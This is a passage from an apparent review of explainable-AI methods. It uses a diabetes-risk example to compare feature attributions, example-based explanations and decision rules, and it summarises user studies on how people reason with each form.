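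The cases also don't show how much each feature counts. Maria's two counterfactuals make S and B look equally important, although S adds more points to her score. Showing each case's score would help, because she could see that losing S lowers her score by 45 points and losing B lowers it by 35. This works because each neighbour differs from her in a single feature. If a neighbour differed in six, she could not tell which of them caused the change.

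Many readers nevertheless infer from counterfactuals how important each feature is. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues showed 200 people explanations of disease-risk predictions, including a counterfactual that gave the glucose level and BMI at which the prediction would have been low risk. Participants judged statements as true, false or impossible to infer. Only 53% correctly judged a statement about what the counterfactual said. Only 39% recognised that they could not infer a statement about the importance of the two features, compared with about 33% expected from guessing. Across the four types of explanation in the study, people who judged a statement true or false when the explanation lacked the necessary information were more confident than people who recognised that they could not infer it.

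Examples are also harder to take in when each record is long. Karolczak and Stefanowski point out that people recognise a picture at a glance but must read a row of 500 columns one value at a time, and they therefore favour prototypes that show only a few related features. Methods that produce such prototypes for tabular data are still undeveloped.

### When an example shows what the model computes

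A k-nearest-neighbours model finds the k training cases closest to a new one and predicts the majority class among them, so those neighbours are the basis of the prediction. Maria's model doesn't work this way. A majority vote among her three nearest profiles would go two to one against flagging her, yet the model flags her. A separate search retrieved those profiles because they resemble hers, and if it measures distance on the inputs alone, it would retrieve the same three whatever model the clinic used.

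In *Wrapper Boxes*, Su, Li and Lease (2023) train a language model as usual, extract its internal representation of each text, and let a simple model such as k-nearest-neighbours make the final prediction from those representations. On two tasks, detecting toxic language and judging whether one sentence follows from another, the simple models performed about as well as the original networks. The neighbours, which are the training examples with the most similar representations, faithfully explain the simple model's predictions but not those of the original network, which may differ.

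Even real neighbours can mislead if the reader sees only some of them. Suppose a model flags a case because three of its five neighbours support a flag, but the screen shows only the nearest three, two of which don't. The explanation then appears to contradict the prediction. Su and colleagues describe the trade-off for developers: showing every neighbour can overwhelm the reader, showing a subset is less faithful, and using fewer neighbours for the prediction may make it less accurate.

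Developers can also use influence functions to find the training cases that shaped the model most. These functions estimate how the model would change if a given case were missing from its training data. Su and colleagues regard the results as after-the-fact estimates, not faithful explanations. Poché and colleagues say the estimates are fragile for deep networks, which often violate the method's mathematical assumptions.

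A counterfactual is easier to check, because anyone with access to the model can run it on the changed case. For typical examples, *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) proposes checking whether cases matched to the same prototype also get the same prediction. If the flagged prototype has all three risk factors and the unflagged prototype has none, each of the eight profiles can be matched to the nearer one. The model flags none of the four profiles matched to the unflagged prototype, but it flags only two of the four matched to the flagged prototype. A patient with S and F, for example, is closer to the flagged prototype but gets no flag.

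### What people learn from examples

*The Effects of Example-Based Explanations in a Machine Learning Interface* (Cai, Jongejan and Holbrook, 2019) compared two kinds of explanation in QuickDraw, an online game in which people draw an object and a neural network tries to recognise it. Each of the 1,150 users saw one kind. Normative explanations showed other drawings of the object the user was asked to draw, and comparative explanations showed similar-looking drawings of other objects. When the network failed to recognise a drawing, users who saw normative examples felt they understood the system better and rated it as more capable. Comparative examples did not always improve users' opinions of the system, possibly because they sometimes exposed the network's limitations.

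These results concern what users felt, not whether they could predict the network's behaviour. A better opinion of the system after a failure may not be desirable. Microsoft's design guidance page *Image recognition* describes the examples as drawings that taught the system what an avocado looks like. The network did learn from such drawings, but the ones on the screen may not have determined its guess.

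Showing people similar cases can also make a model's errors look more reasonable. In two experiments with 349 participants in total, *Play MNIST For Me!* (2021) paired a neural network with a separate system that retrieved similar cases. People who saw these cases judged the network's misclassifications to be more correct.

Röber and colleagues ran a more direct test of counterfactuals with 236 online participants. Each person got no explanation, feature importance scores, a point counterfactual with one value per feature, or an interval counterfactual with a range of values. For Maria, a point counterfactual might be a BMI of 29, and an interval counterfactual any BMI from 27 to 29. Participants first estimated the true prices of 20 houses while seeing the AI's prediction and any explanation they were given. Estimates were significantly closer with interval counterfactuals than with no explanation,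 but not with point counterfactuals.

Röber and colleagues offer only weak evidence for their conclusions that intervals improve understanding of the model and are superior to the other explanations. They found no significant differences between the explanation types, and estimating a house's true price is not the same as understanding the AI. In the next 20 trials, participants predicted the AI's output without first seeing an explanation, and no group did significantly better than another. When participants later chose between their own estimate and the AI's, those who had seen intervals chose the AI's more often than the group without explanations, but only when they could see all the features.

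Counterfactuals may not make people more confident in their decisions. In *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025), an experiment on predictions about business processes, people's confidence rose after they saw rules or feature importance, but not after they saw counterfactuals.

The most favourable evidence for example-based explanations comes from medical imaging. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) reviewed 51 studies and found the most consistently positive results for example-based methods, which appeared in 11 of them. In one study of 16 clinicians, accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9% with similar cases. The strongest study found that counterfactual images increased trust and satisfaction more than heatmaps did, but its 118 participants were not medical experts. In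 a study of six clinicians, explanations based on prototypes and concept scores raised confidence in the AI's wrong predictions as well as its correct ones.

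## What does a rule-based explanation tell you, and what does it leave out?

Maria's nearest cases could not show her whether the model flags everyone with high blood sugar (S) and a BMI of 30 or more (B), or everyone with any two risk factors. Three rules settle the question:

- IF S AND B THEN flag
- IF no S THEN no flag
- IF no B THEN no flag

The first rule would not be enough by itself, because it doesn't cover patients who have only S and a family history (F). A reader who takes "if" to mean "only if" would guess correctly here, but the same reading can lead to wrong guesses about other models.

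### Sets, lists and trees

The three rules form a decision set, in which every line holds independently of the others. In a decision list, a line applies only if the conditions of all earlier lines failed:

- IF no S THEN no flag
- ELSE IF B THEN flag
- ELSE no flag

This list gives the same flags as the set, but its lines must be read in order. Read alone, the second line becomes "IF B THEN flag", which is wrong for two of the four profiles with B.

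A decision tree arranges the conditions as a series of tests. One tree for Maria's flag tests blood sugar and then, if it is high, BMI. Another tests BMI first and produces the same flags, so the feature at the top of a tree is not necessarily the most important. A path can also include an unnecessary test. If the tree began with family history, Maria's path would be "no F, S, B", although S and B alone guarantee her flag. In an example tree from Marques-Silva and Huang, one path tests four features when three of them guarantee the prediction.

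Rules suit flags better than they suit scores. A tree for Maria's flag needs only three leaves, but a tree that reproduces the scores would need eight, one for each profile.

### Precision and coverage

Coverage is the share of all cases that meet a rule's conditions. Precision is the share of those covered cases for which the model makes the prediction in the rule. If all eight profiles count equally, the rules that apply to Maria include these:

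| Rule | Profiles covered | Profiles flagged | Coverage | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IF S THEN flag | 4 | 2 | 50% | 50% |
| IF B THEN flag | 4 | 2 | 50% | 50% |
| IF S AND B THEN flag | 2 | 2 | 25% | 100% |
| IF S AND B AND no F THEN flag | 1 | 1 | 12.5% | 100% |

Adding a condition can never increase coverage, so it is worth doing only if it makes the rule more precise. The last rule is true, but its extra condition halves the coverage without improving precision.

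### What Maria's rule hides

The rule "IF S AND B THEN flag" shows that Maria's flag depends on both features, which her list of contributions to the score did not show. However, the rule doesn't show that she is 15 points above the threshold. The clinic could set the threshold anywhere above 50 and up to 75 without changing the rule, even though at 75 she would only just qualify. The rule also doesn't show that blood sugar adds more points than BMI.

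The word AND in a rule doesn't show that the features interact in the score either. The model 10 + 37.5·S + 27.5·B + 10·F, which matched Maria's attributions without an interaction, flags the same two profiles as the original model, so its rules are identical. Both features are necessary because neither contributes enough points alone, whether or not the model adds a bonus for having both.

### Using rules as the model, or fitting a surrogate

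If the clinic replaced its formula with the three rules, it would get the same flags, and the rules would be both the model and its explanation. Replacing a model with rules is rarely this easy. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, warn that using an interpretable model often means giving up accuracy. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, write that almost no interpretable rule-based system suits text or images.

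A developer who wants to keep a complex model can fit a surrogate, a simple model trained to copy its predictions. Fidelity measures how well the copy matches. In its simplest form, with T as the surrogate and f as the model, it is

fidelity = number of test cases where T(x) = f(x) / number of test cases

Suppose a surrogate flags everyone with high blood sugar. It agrees with Maria's model on six of the eight profiles, a fidelity of 75%. But a surrogate that never flags anyone also scores 75%. For problems with two classes, Bastani and colleagues therefore have good reason to use the F1 score, which accounts for both false flags and missed ones. The blood-sugar surrogate has an F1 score of 0.67, and the one that never flags anyone has a score of 0.

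Bastani and colleagues build a surrogate tree from the root down. At each branch, their method generates artificial cases that would reach that point, runs the complex model on them, and picks the question that best separates its predictions. They tested the method on a random forest (a model that combines many trees) that predicted diabetes risk from 384 features. Repeated runs produced different trees, so two doctors could read noticeably different explanations of the same forest. With 20,000 samples, two trees matched on an average of 67% of their corresponding questions, compared with 25% for an older method.

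Fidelity also measures only how well the rules match the model's predictions. The diabetes forest had an F1 score of 0.24 against patients' actual outcomes, so even rules that matched it perfectly would be a poor guide to who has diabetes.

### Searching for a rule around one case

Ribeiro and colleagues object that a simple surrogate cannot fully capture a complex model, and that readers can't tell where it goes wrong. Their method, Anchors, instead looks for a rule that applies to the case in question and is precise enough. A rule A is an anchor for case x if

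E[1(f(z) = f(x))] ≥ τ, with z drawn from D(z | A)

Here z is an altered copy of x that still meets the rule's conditions, and D is the distribution the copies are drawn from. The expression 1(…) equals 1 when the two predictions match and 0 otherwise, so its average is the rule's precision. Ribeiro and colleagues set the required precision, τ, to 0.95. The method selects the anchor with the greatest coverage among those it finds.

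For Maria, the search starts with an empty rule that covers everyone. Its precision is 25%, because the model flags two of the eight profiles. Adding S or B raises the precision to 50%, while adding "no F" leaves it at 25%. Combining S and B raises it to 100%, which is enough. With a real model, the method must estimate precision from samples, and it concentrates them on the most promising rules. It also keeps several candidates at each step, so one poor early choice doesn't spoil the result.

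Rules are not always global. Like Anchors, LORE produces local rules, which it gets by fitting a small tree to artificial cases near the one being explained. Even a global rule set contains local explanations, because the rule that applies to a case can serve as the explanation for it (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2018, *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*).

Precise local rules may apply to very few other cases. Ribeiro and colleagues tested anchors on three tabular datasets with three models each. Average precision on new cases ranged from 93.4% to 99.7%, but average coverage ranged from 1.1% to 28.6%. Understanding the whole model requires several anchors, and two that apply to the same case can give different predictions. For one model that predicted whether released prisoners would be rearrested, a single anchor covered 4.8% of cases on average, while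 ten anchors selected for their joint coverage covered about half. One of the model's anchors predicted rearrest for unmarried black men who had one to five priors and whose crime was not against property. Ribeiro and colleagues concluded that using the model for bail decisions would be unfair.

Anchors can also become very long near a decision boundary. One man had a predicted probability of 0.57 of earning more than $50,000, and his anchor had conditions on nine of his twelve features. A long rule can be a sign that a prediction is near the boundary, but a short rule doesn't guarantee that it is far away. Maria's rule would have two conditions even if the threshold were 75.

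An anchor also depends on which cases the method samples. Suppose 96% of the sampled patients have a BMI of 30 or more. "IF S THEN flag" then has a precision of 96%, which meets the 95% requirement, and it covers more patients than "IF S AND B THEN flag". Anchors would return the shorter rule, so Maria would not learn that getting her BMI below 30 would cancel her flag.

### Rules with a guarantee

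Abductive explanations avoid this problem by requiring a guarantee. They are the minimal, prediction-guaranteeing sets of features that Marques-Silva and Huang use to define relevance. If κ is the model and v is the case, a set X of features is an abductive explanation when it meets two conditions:

- For every possible case x, if xᵢ = vᵢ for all features i in X, then κ(x) = κ(v).
- Removing any feature from X breaks this guarantee.

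A contrastive explanation answers the question "Why not some other prediction?" It is a minimal set of features whose values someone could change, while keeping all the others fixed, to get a different prediction. The table compares Maria with a patient who has no risk factors:

| Patient | Prediction | Abductive explanations | Contrastive explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maria | flag | {S, B} | {S} and {B} |
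| No risk factors | no flag | {S} and {B} | {S, B} |

As Maria's counterfactual examples showed, changing either S or B cancels her flag. The other patient has normal blood sugar and a BMI under 30. Either one alone guarantees no flag, so both would have to change for the patient to be flagged. In every model, each abductive explanation is a minimal set of features that includes at least one from every contrastive explanation, and vice versa. An algorithm that has found all the explanations of one kind can therefore work out the other kind.

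A contrastive explanation gives less information than a counterfactual example because it lists the features to change without giving their new values. If the model received BMI as a number, the set {BMI} would mean that some other BMI would remove Maria's flag, but she would not know which one.

Marques-Silva and Huang say that the rules Anchors produces may be logically unsound, whereas abductive explanations are always sound. They acknowledge that checking every possible case can take a great deal of computation. Those cases also include patients who may not exist. If everyone with high blood sugar also had a BMI of 30 or more, "IF S THEN flag" would be right for every real patient, but the abductive explanation would still include B. The guarantee of soundness is valuable to someone auditing the model's logic, but it can make a rule longer than it needs to be to describe real patients.

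### What makes rules slow to read

Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, tested which kinds of complexity slow readers down. They showed people a decision set, some facts about an imaginary alien, and a recommended meal or medicine. Participants had to judge whether the recommendation followed from the rules. Using aliens prevented them from relying on what they already knew about food or medicine. The researchers recruited 600 people and analysed the results of 452, mainly excluding those who failed the practice questions. The table shows how many seconds each change added to correct answers:

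| Change to the rules | Meals | Medicines |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 3.8 | 3.3 |
| One more term in each output | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| One more new concept | 8.4 | 4.6 |
| One more repetition of the input conditions | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| Naming new concepts instead of spelling them out | 15.3 | 11.8 |

The effects of output terms, and of repetition in the medicine task, were not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Some rule sets introduced a new concept by defining a name, such as "windy", on a separate line for a combination of conditions, such as "checking the news or coughing". The researchers had expected such names to save time, but people answered faster when the rules spelled out the full combination. With a name, readers may have to move between several lines. The changes had little effect on accuracy, perhaps because the researchers had told participants to put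 accuracy before speed.

A follow-up study, Lage, Chen and colleagues' *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), recruited 900 people and analysed responses from 367 of them. New concepts again slowed people most, by about 6 seconds each, compared with about 1 second for each extra line. Repetition had no significant effect. Participants also had to predict recommendations, and to decide whether changing one fact would change whether a recommendation was right. They were less accurate on the questions about changes than on the predictions, and usually slower. Maria would face this harder kind of question if she used a rule set to work out how to avoid a flag.

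The layout of rules also affects how easily people can use them. Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011) compared decision tables, trees and two kinds of rules in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule*. People were significantly more accurate, faster and more confident with tables, and clearly preferred them for ease of use. The list of Maria's eight profiles and their flags is a decision table. The weakness of such tables is their size, since a full table doubles in length with each added yes-or-no feature.

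Other studies have favoured different layouts, and *RuleMatrix* (2018), a paper on visualising rules, reports no consensus that trees are best. *Visualizing Rule Sets* (2021) describes one experiment where trees worked better than tables for following investment strategies, and another where structured text worked better than both for identifying specific conditions. It also cites a study in which people interpreted decision sets more accurately and efficiently than decision lists. The best layout probably depends on the question the reader is trying to answer.

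### Why people may prefer longer rules

Short rules are quicker to read, but people don't necessarily find them more convincing. Fürnkranz and colleagues showed online participants 158 pairs of rules and asked which rule in each pair was more plausible. The two rules differed in length but covered similar numbers of cases. Participants tended to prefer the longer rule when the rules were about poisonous mushrooms or the quality of life in cities. Length made no clear difference for rules about traffic accidents or film ratings.

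Some participants may have misunderstood the word "and". In everyday speech, "friends and colleagues" usually includes people who are only one or the other, whereas a rule with "and" covers only cases that meet both conditions. When the researchers repeated the experiment with test questions that checked whether participants understood this, the preference for longer rules disappeared for cities and weakened for mushrooms. The share of people who failed the entry quiz also rose, from 11% to 31% for cities and from 13% to 44% for mushrooms.

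Both problems could affect Maria. She might read "patients with high blood sugar and a BMI of 30 or more" as describing two separate groups and conclude that either feature is enough for a flag. She might also find "IF S AND B AND no F THEN flag" more convincing because it is more detailed, and wrongly infer that having no family history contributed to her flag.

### Letting people edit the rules

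People who disagree with a rule can usually do nothing about it. Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Editable XAI*, let people rewrite a decision tree and then converted their version into a neural network that followed it. Their 43 participants worked on three tasks: predicting incomes, house prices and heart disease. One group could only read the AI's tree, a second wrote and edited rules alone, and a third could also ask the software to improve the thresholds or the structure of their tree. For each case, participants predicted the AI's answer before and after seeing the tree. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions:

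| Group | Income | House price | Heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read only, tree hidden | 66.6 | 61.6 | 60.5 |
| Read only, tree visible | 77.1 | 61.9 | 74.4 |
| Edited alone, tree hidden | 80.6 | 82.5 | 89.2 |
| Edited alone, tree visible | 87.5 | 89.6 | 92.8 |
| Edited with AI help, tree hidden | 81.4 | 80.6 | 84.4 |
| Edited with AI help, tree visible | 91.9 | 87.6 | 93.9 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that editing improves understanding, because people remember what they produce better than what they only read. But the groups predicted different models. The editors predicted a model built from their own rules, and one of them said, "I know the rule well because I created it." The readers predicted a model that the researchers had deliberately trained on different data from the guideline rules they gave participants. The results show that people can predict a model that follows their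 own reasoning, but not that editing helps them understand an existing model they disagree with.

Editing also made the AI less accurate on the kind of data used to train the original model. Accuracy on that data was 78.9% in the read-only group, 59.8% when people edited alone and 69.9% when they had AI help. On data that matched the guidelines, accuracy was 49.5%, 71.4% and 75.7%, respectively. Whether the edits improved the AI therefore depends on which data better represent the cases it will face.

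The read-only results for house prices also show that a faithful tree can fail to help readers. Across the study, the house-price trees agreed with their neural networks about 97% of the time, yet readers who could see the tree correctly predicted the AI's answer only 61.9% of the time. The conflicting guideline rules may have confused them. One reader complained that the tree predicted a low price for a house with more bedrooms "when logically it should be high".

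## What steps of reasoning does each form ask of its reader?

Even an explanation as faithful as the house-price trees can fail, because readers have to reason from it to a conclusion about the prediction and can make mistakes in that reasoning. *GFGE* (2026), a framework for unifying explanation methods, therefore describes explanation as both a product and a process that depends on what the recipient already believes and expects.

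Jin and colleagues' comparison of features to words and forms to types of sentence separates two ways of going wrong. Take high blood sugar in three sentences about Maria's model:

- High blood sugar contributed 37.5 points to Maria's score.
- The model did not flag a patient who had high blood sugar and a BMI under 30.
- If a patient has high blood sugar and a BMI of 30 or more, the model flags that patient.

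Someone who has never heard of BMI will struggle with the last two sentences, whatever their structure, but even someone who knows all the words may draw a false conclusion from one sentence and a correct one from another. Jin, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Transcending XAI Algorithm Boundaries through End-User-Inspired Design*, call features the "common backbone" of the forms, and each form arranges them into its own reasoning chain. An explanation therefore needs both features that people can interpret and a process for reasoning with them. Neural networks often lack interpretable features, because their internal features may not match anything a person could name.

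The comparison with language is imperfect, because vocabulary and grammar are usually enough to understand a sentence, but an explanation often leaves out a step that the reader has to fill in.

### Maria's four chains

A reasoning chain is the series of steps a reader takes from what an explanation states to a conclusion about the prediction. In the table, Maria wants to know why the model flagged her. S, B and F again stand for high blood sugar, a BMI of 30 or more and a family history of diabetes.

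| Form | What Maria reads | Her steps | What she must supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Baseline 10, S +37.5, B +27.5, F 0 | Weigh the contributions and add them to get 75 | The threshold of 60 |
| Similar example | A patient with S, B and F: flag | Compare the two records and carry the flag over by analogy | A reason to think that S and B matter and F doesn't |
| Counterfactual example | A patient with S alone: no flag | Find the one difference and conclude that her BMI made the difference | A judgement about which other patients this applies to |
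| Decision rule | IF S AND B THEN flag | Check that she meets both conditions and deduce the flag | Nothing, if the rule has no exceptions |

A reader can easily add contributions, but subtracting one can give the wrong answer. Suppose the clinic lowered its threshold to 45. Maria might subtract the 27.5 points for BMI from her score of 75, get 47.5 and conclude that she would still be flagged if she lost weight. She would actually score 40 and not be flagged, because she would also lose the bonus for having both features.

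Analogy depends on knowing which similarities matter. Maria's nearest cases got different predictions, and their records don't show her which one to carry over.

With a counterfactual, Maria's conclusion about herself is sound because only one feature differs. She would be wrong to conclude that a high BMI is enough for a flag, since a patient with B alone scores 30.

A rule requires no further reasoning from the reader until she asks how to avoid the flag. She can't answer that from the rule alone, because conditions outside the rule could also trigger the flag, but she can answer it from the counterfactual example. The reasoning a reader must do therefore depends on her question as well as the form of explanation.

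### Kinds of reasoning and their biases

*XAI Framework of Reasoned Explanations* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2019) links explanation techniques to theories of how people think. The framework covers how people reason carefully, which explanations support that reasoning, how mental shortcuts cause errors, and how explanations could correct them. A developer starts with the users' reasoning goals and likely biases, then uses the framework to choose suitable explanations.

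Maria's chains of reasoning fit the framework's categories fairly well. Applying a rule is deduction, which goes from premises to a conclusion. Using a similar case is analogy, which Wang and colleagues call a weak form of induction because it considers only one instance. An attribution supports causal attribution, in which people name the factors that influenced an outcome. A counterfactual supports contrastive explanation, in which people explain why an expected outcome did not happen. Maria's doctor might also reason abductively, from her symptoms to the most likely diagnosis, and treat the model's output as one more clue.

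Each kind of reasoning can fail. People using the representativeness heuristic judge a case by its resemblance to one they have seen before, so a single vivid example could mislead them. People with confirmation bias look for evidence that supports a hypothesis they have already chosen. Wang and colleagues suggest countering confirmation bias by showing how common each outcome is or showing feature attributions.

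They applied the framework to a diagnostic tool for intensive care that displayed a patient's measurements over time, attributions for vital signs, and counterfactual rules. A clinician could see, for instance, that low oxygen saturation and low blood pressure contributed to a prediction of shock. The team also ran a co-design exercise with clinicians, which can show whether a tool makes sense to its users but not whether attributions reduce confirmation bias. Experiments that compare forms of explanation directly come closer to testing these links.

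### Weights against rules

Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), who developed CoAX, carried out the most detailed comparison in *Rules or Weights?*. They first asked 24 undergraduates to think aloud while working with an AI that classified wines or mushrooms from six features. Each student used two global explanations, a decision tree and a list of weights from a linear formula. Students had to multiply these weights by the features' values, a step that Maria's list of contributions did not require.

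The students did two tasks. One was predicting the AI's label, as in the CoAX study. The other was counterfactual simulation, in which they changed one feature, by as little as possible, to make the AI give the other label. The researchers identified seven strategies:

| Task | Explanation | Strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the label | Weights | Multiply the most influential weights by their values and roughly add the results |
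| Predict the label | Weights | Note which values look high or low and judge which label they favour overall |
| Predict the label | Rules | Follow the tree from the top, comparing values with thresholds |
| Change the label | Weights | Calculate how far the total must move and divide by one feature's weight |
| Change the label | Weights | Move an influential feature until the label seems likely to change |
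| Change the label | Rules | Move a value across one of the tree's thresholds |
| Change the label | Either | Repeat a change from an earlier case |

One student needed to cancel a total of 290 and divided it by the feature's weight of 90, finding that the feature had to change by a little over 3. Another found such calculations too hard when the total was close to zero. Only the last strategy in the table appeared with both explanations, which suggests that the form of an explanation influences how people reason. But the experimenters partly guided the students, and students could hardly follow a tree when none was shown.

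The researchers then tested 340 people online, after excluding another 300 who failed a comprehension check. Participants saw weights, rules, or a random mix of the two, but only in some trials. Each person did 40 trials of each task.

Rules helped people predict the label mainly while the rules were visible. Accuracy on the mushroom data was 78.7% with the tree visible and 63.9% with it hidden, and on the wine data it was 74.8% and 63.9%. Hiding the weights made no significant difference. With the explanations hidden, people who had learned weights did better on the wine data than those who had learned rules, at 72.3% against 63.9%. With the explanations visible, rules did better than weights on the mushroom data, at 78.7% against 65.6%. Rawshan and colleagues suggest that this was because the mushroom tree was slightly smaller and the mushroom features had less linear effects.

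Changing the label was harder. On the wine data, 43.6% of attempts succeeded with weights and 26.8% with rules. The mushroom data showed no significant difference. The wine result is surprising, because a tree shows exactly where its prediction changes. It may be explained by the tree being a surrogate, whose thresholds were not the AI's. People in the rules group made smaller changes, so some of them probably reasoned correctly from the tree but failed because a value just past its threshold was not past the AI's.

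### How CoXAM models the reader

To explain these results, Rawshan and colleagues built CoXAM, a computer model of a person using weights or rules. It has three parts.

The first part is memory. CoXAM stores each weight as one item, but it splits each branching point of a tree into a feature, a threshold and the branches that follow. How easily it recalls an item depends on

activation = ln(Σ t^(−0.5)) − mismatches + noise

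where t is the time since each earlier use, and mismatches are differences between the item and what the person is trying to recall. Ignoring mismatches and noise, an item last used 4 and 16 seconds ago has an activation of ln(0.5 + 0.25) = −0.29. An item used only once, 16 seconds ago, has an activation of −1.39 and is harder to recall. Following three branching points from memory takes about ten successful recalls, including the final label. Forgetting one of six weights loses only part of the sum, whereas forgetting one threshold can end the search. This would explain why hiding the tree hurt people more than hiding the weights.

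The second part turns evidence into a choice. For weights, the strength of the evidence is

e = |sum of contributions| / sum of |contributions|

Contributions of +30, +20 and +10 all have the same sign, so e is 1. Contributions of +30, +20 and −40 nearly cancel, so e is 10/90, or about 0.11. When e is low, CoXAM takes longer and its answer is closer to a guess.

The third part picks a strategy by weighing accuracy against time:

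value = chance of a correct answer − γ × expected time

Here γ is how much the person minds spending a second. If γ is 0.01, a strategy that takes two seconds longer has to be more than 2 percentage points more accurate to be worth choosing.

In the simulations, weights led to different reasoning on different data. On the wine data, judging by eye was 73.3% accurate and rough calculation 48.1%, so CoXAM mostly judged by eye. On the mushroom data, rough calculation was more accurate, at 62.7% against 52.8%, and CoXAM mostly calculated. The mushroom task had smaller numbers, which made the arithmetic easier. CoXAM also attributed about 43% of the attempts to change a label using rules to repeating an earlier change, a quick strategy that worked badly.

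These strategy shares are inferences from people's answers, since the online participants did not report how they reasoned. CoXAM's accuracy correlated with human accuracy at 0.91 for predicting labels and 0.72 for changing them. Those correlations are somewhat inflated because the researchers had tuned the model to the same participants' answers.

### Features against examples

Deciding whether to believe an AI's output, unlike predicting it, requires a person to compare the explanation with what they know about the world. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, studied how 26 people did this. Half judged whether someone earned more than $50,000, and the other half guessed someone's profession from a short biography.

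Each participant first judged 16 cases alone, then judged the same cases again with an AI prediction and an explanation while thinking aloud. For eight cases, the explanation was a feature attribution from LIME. For the other eight, it was the two most similar training cases, each with the AI's prediction and the true answer. The researchers chose the cases so that the AI was right on 62.5% of them. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions:

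| Task | Alone | With AI and attributions | With AI and examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 61.1 | 60.6 | 71.1 |
| Profession | 60.0 | 64.4 | 71.2 |

With examples, people did better than they did alone and better than the AI. Copying the true answers of the similar cases would have been right only 63% of the time for income and 60% for profession, so people were not simply doing that. The improvement over working alone was statistically significant for profession (p = 0.04) but not quite for income (p = 0.07). Chen and colleagues advise readers to focus on the trends because the study was small.

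The main difference was in how people handled the AI's mistakes. In the 78 decisions where people saw attributions for a wrong prediction, they had been right 31 times alone but were right only 16 times with the AI. In the 78 decisions with examples, the number of correct answers fell only from 38 to 34. Chen and colleagues' counts also show when the examples helped:

| AI's record on the two similar cases | Decisions where the AI was wrong | Correct final decisions |
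|---|---|---|
| Wrong on both | 23 | 20 |
| Wrong on one | 22 | 5 |
| Right on both | 33 | 9 |

People nearly always rejected a wrong prediction if the AI had also been wrong on both similar cases, and usually accepted it otherwise. The 23 decisions where the AI had been wrong on both cases were not all easy. In eight of them the participant had been wrong when working alone, and seven of those eight ended with the right answer.

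This suggests that people used the examples more to check the AI's record than to learn how it worked. They reasoned that the AI had failed on similar cases, so it was probably failing again. This is still reasoning by analogy, but it depended on the true answers, and the attributions came with nothing equivalent. The comparison therefore favours similar cases with known outcomes, but it cannot show that examples in general are better than attributions. Chen and colleagues note that an earlier experiment used only examples the AI had classified correctly and found no advantage for them.

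In the think-aloud recordings, attributions misled people in several ways. In eight income decisions, people abandoned a correct answer for the AI's wrong one. In five of these they said they had no strong view and deferred to the AI, and in the other three they agreed with the attributions after considering only some of the features. That looks like confirmation bias, which attributions should reduce according to Wang and colleagues' framework. Others rejected a correct prediction because they disagreed with the exact size of one weight. In the biography task, the highlighted words also drew attention away from the text, and one person said the highlights made them "think less".

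People's preferences did not match these results. Eleven participants preferred attributions, ten preferred examples and five had no preference. Of the eleven who preferred attributions, often because attributions were quicker to take in, seven had made better decisions with examples. This shows that people can prefer the less useful form, but not how often they do. Each person made only eight decisions with each form, and most people would be expected to do better with the form that had the higher average, whichever they preferred.

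Most participants were also experienced with machine learning, and 42% called themselves experts, so they may have been unusually alert to signs of an unreliable model. Thinking aloud probably made them more careful too.

### Rules against examples

van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating XAI*, compared rules with examples in two experiments, each with 45 participants. Participants imagined that they had type 1 diabetes and were using a system that advised a higher or lower dose of insulin than usual. They received rules, examples or no explanation. A rule explanation gave the threshold at which the advice would change, such as a temperature. An example explanation described two past situations, one where the same advice had been correct and one where different advice had been. The researchers expected rules to give people a better understanding of the system, and examples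 to be more persuasive.

In the first experiment, participants saw the advice for 18 situations, then predicted the advice for 30 new ones and picked the factor that decided it. People who had seen rules were significantly better than either of the other groups at picking the deciding factor, but not at predicting the advice, even though the rules had given them the thresholds. They also felt they understood the system better than people without explanations did, but participants' sense of how well they understood it did not correlate significantly with their scores.

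Part of the reason may be that participants could rely on common sense. Even without explanations, they picked the deciding factor nearly 70% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Someone who suspects that exercise calls for less insulin can often answer correctly without a rule. But exact thresholds matter for borderline cases, and many participants said they found it hard to apply the explanations to new situations.

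In the second experiment, the system's advice was correct only two thirds of the time, and some of its thresholds were wrong. For example, it treated exercise as a reason for a lower dose only above 20 minutes, when the correct threshold was 17. A person who applied that rule perfectly to 18 minutes of exercise would get the wrong dose. To avoid the mistake, participants had to learn the correct threshold from feedback on their earlier decisions and notice that it differed from the system's.

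Neither rules nor examples significantly improved people's decisions. Both made people follow the advice more often than without an explanation, whether the advice was right or wrong. The effect was clear for examples (p < 0.001) but borderline for rules (p = 0.049), and the result depended on excluding one participant who had rarely followed the advice. The difference between rules and examples was not significant (p = 0.068). The results therefore only partly support the expected contrast between informative rules and persuasive examples.

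van der Waa and colleagues wrote the explanations by hand, so no algorithm's errors affected the results. They also acknowledge that people may need more than 18 situations to work out a threshold from examples. With more practice, the examples might have done better.

### Does form matter more than task and prior knowledge?

The form of an explanation limits which steps a reader can take, but none of these experiments supports a fixed match between each form and one kind of reasoning. The data and people's own knowledge often seem to matter more than the form. None of the three studies randomly varied how much participants knew, so the size of this difference is still unknown.

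Prior knowledge can make an explanation irrelevant. One of Chen and colleagues' participants knew that some truck drivers earn good money and ignored the AI's prediction. Others sometimes skipped the explanation when the AI agreed with their strong view. Prior knowledge can also change how a reader interprets an explanation. When the AI predicted "professor" and highlighted medical words, one participant decided that the person could be a professor of medicine and accepted the prediction. Several participants reasoned with features that were not in the explanation, such as a "career stage" they inferred from age, education and occupation.

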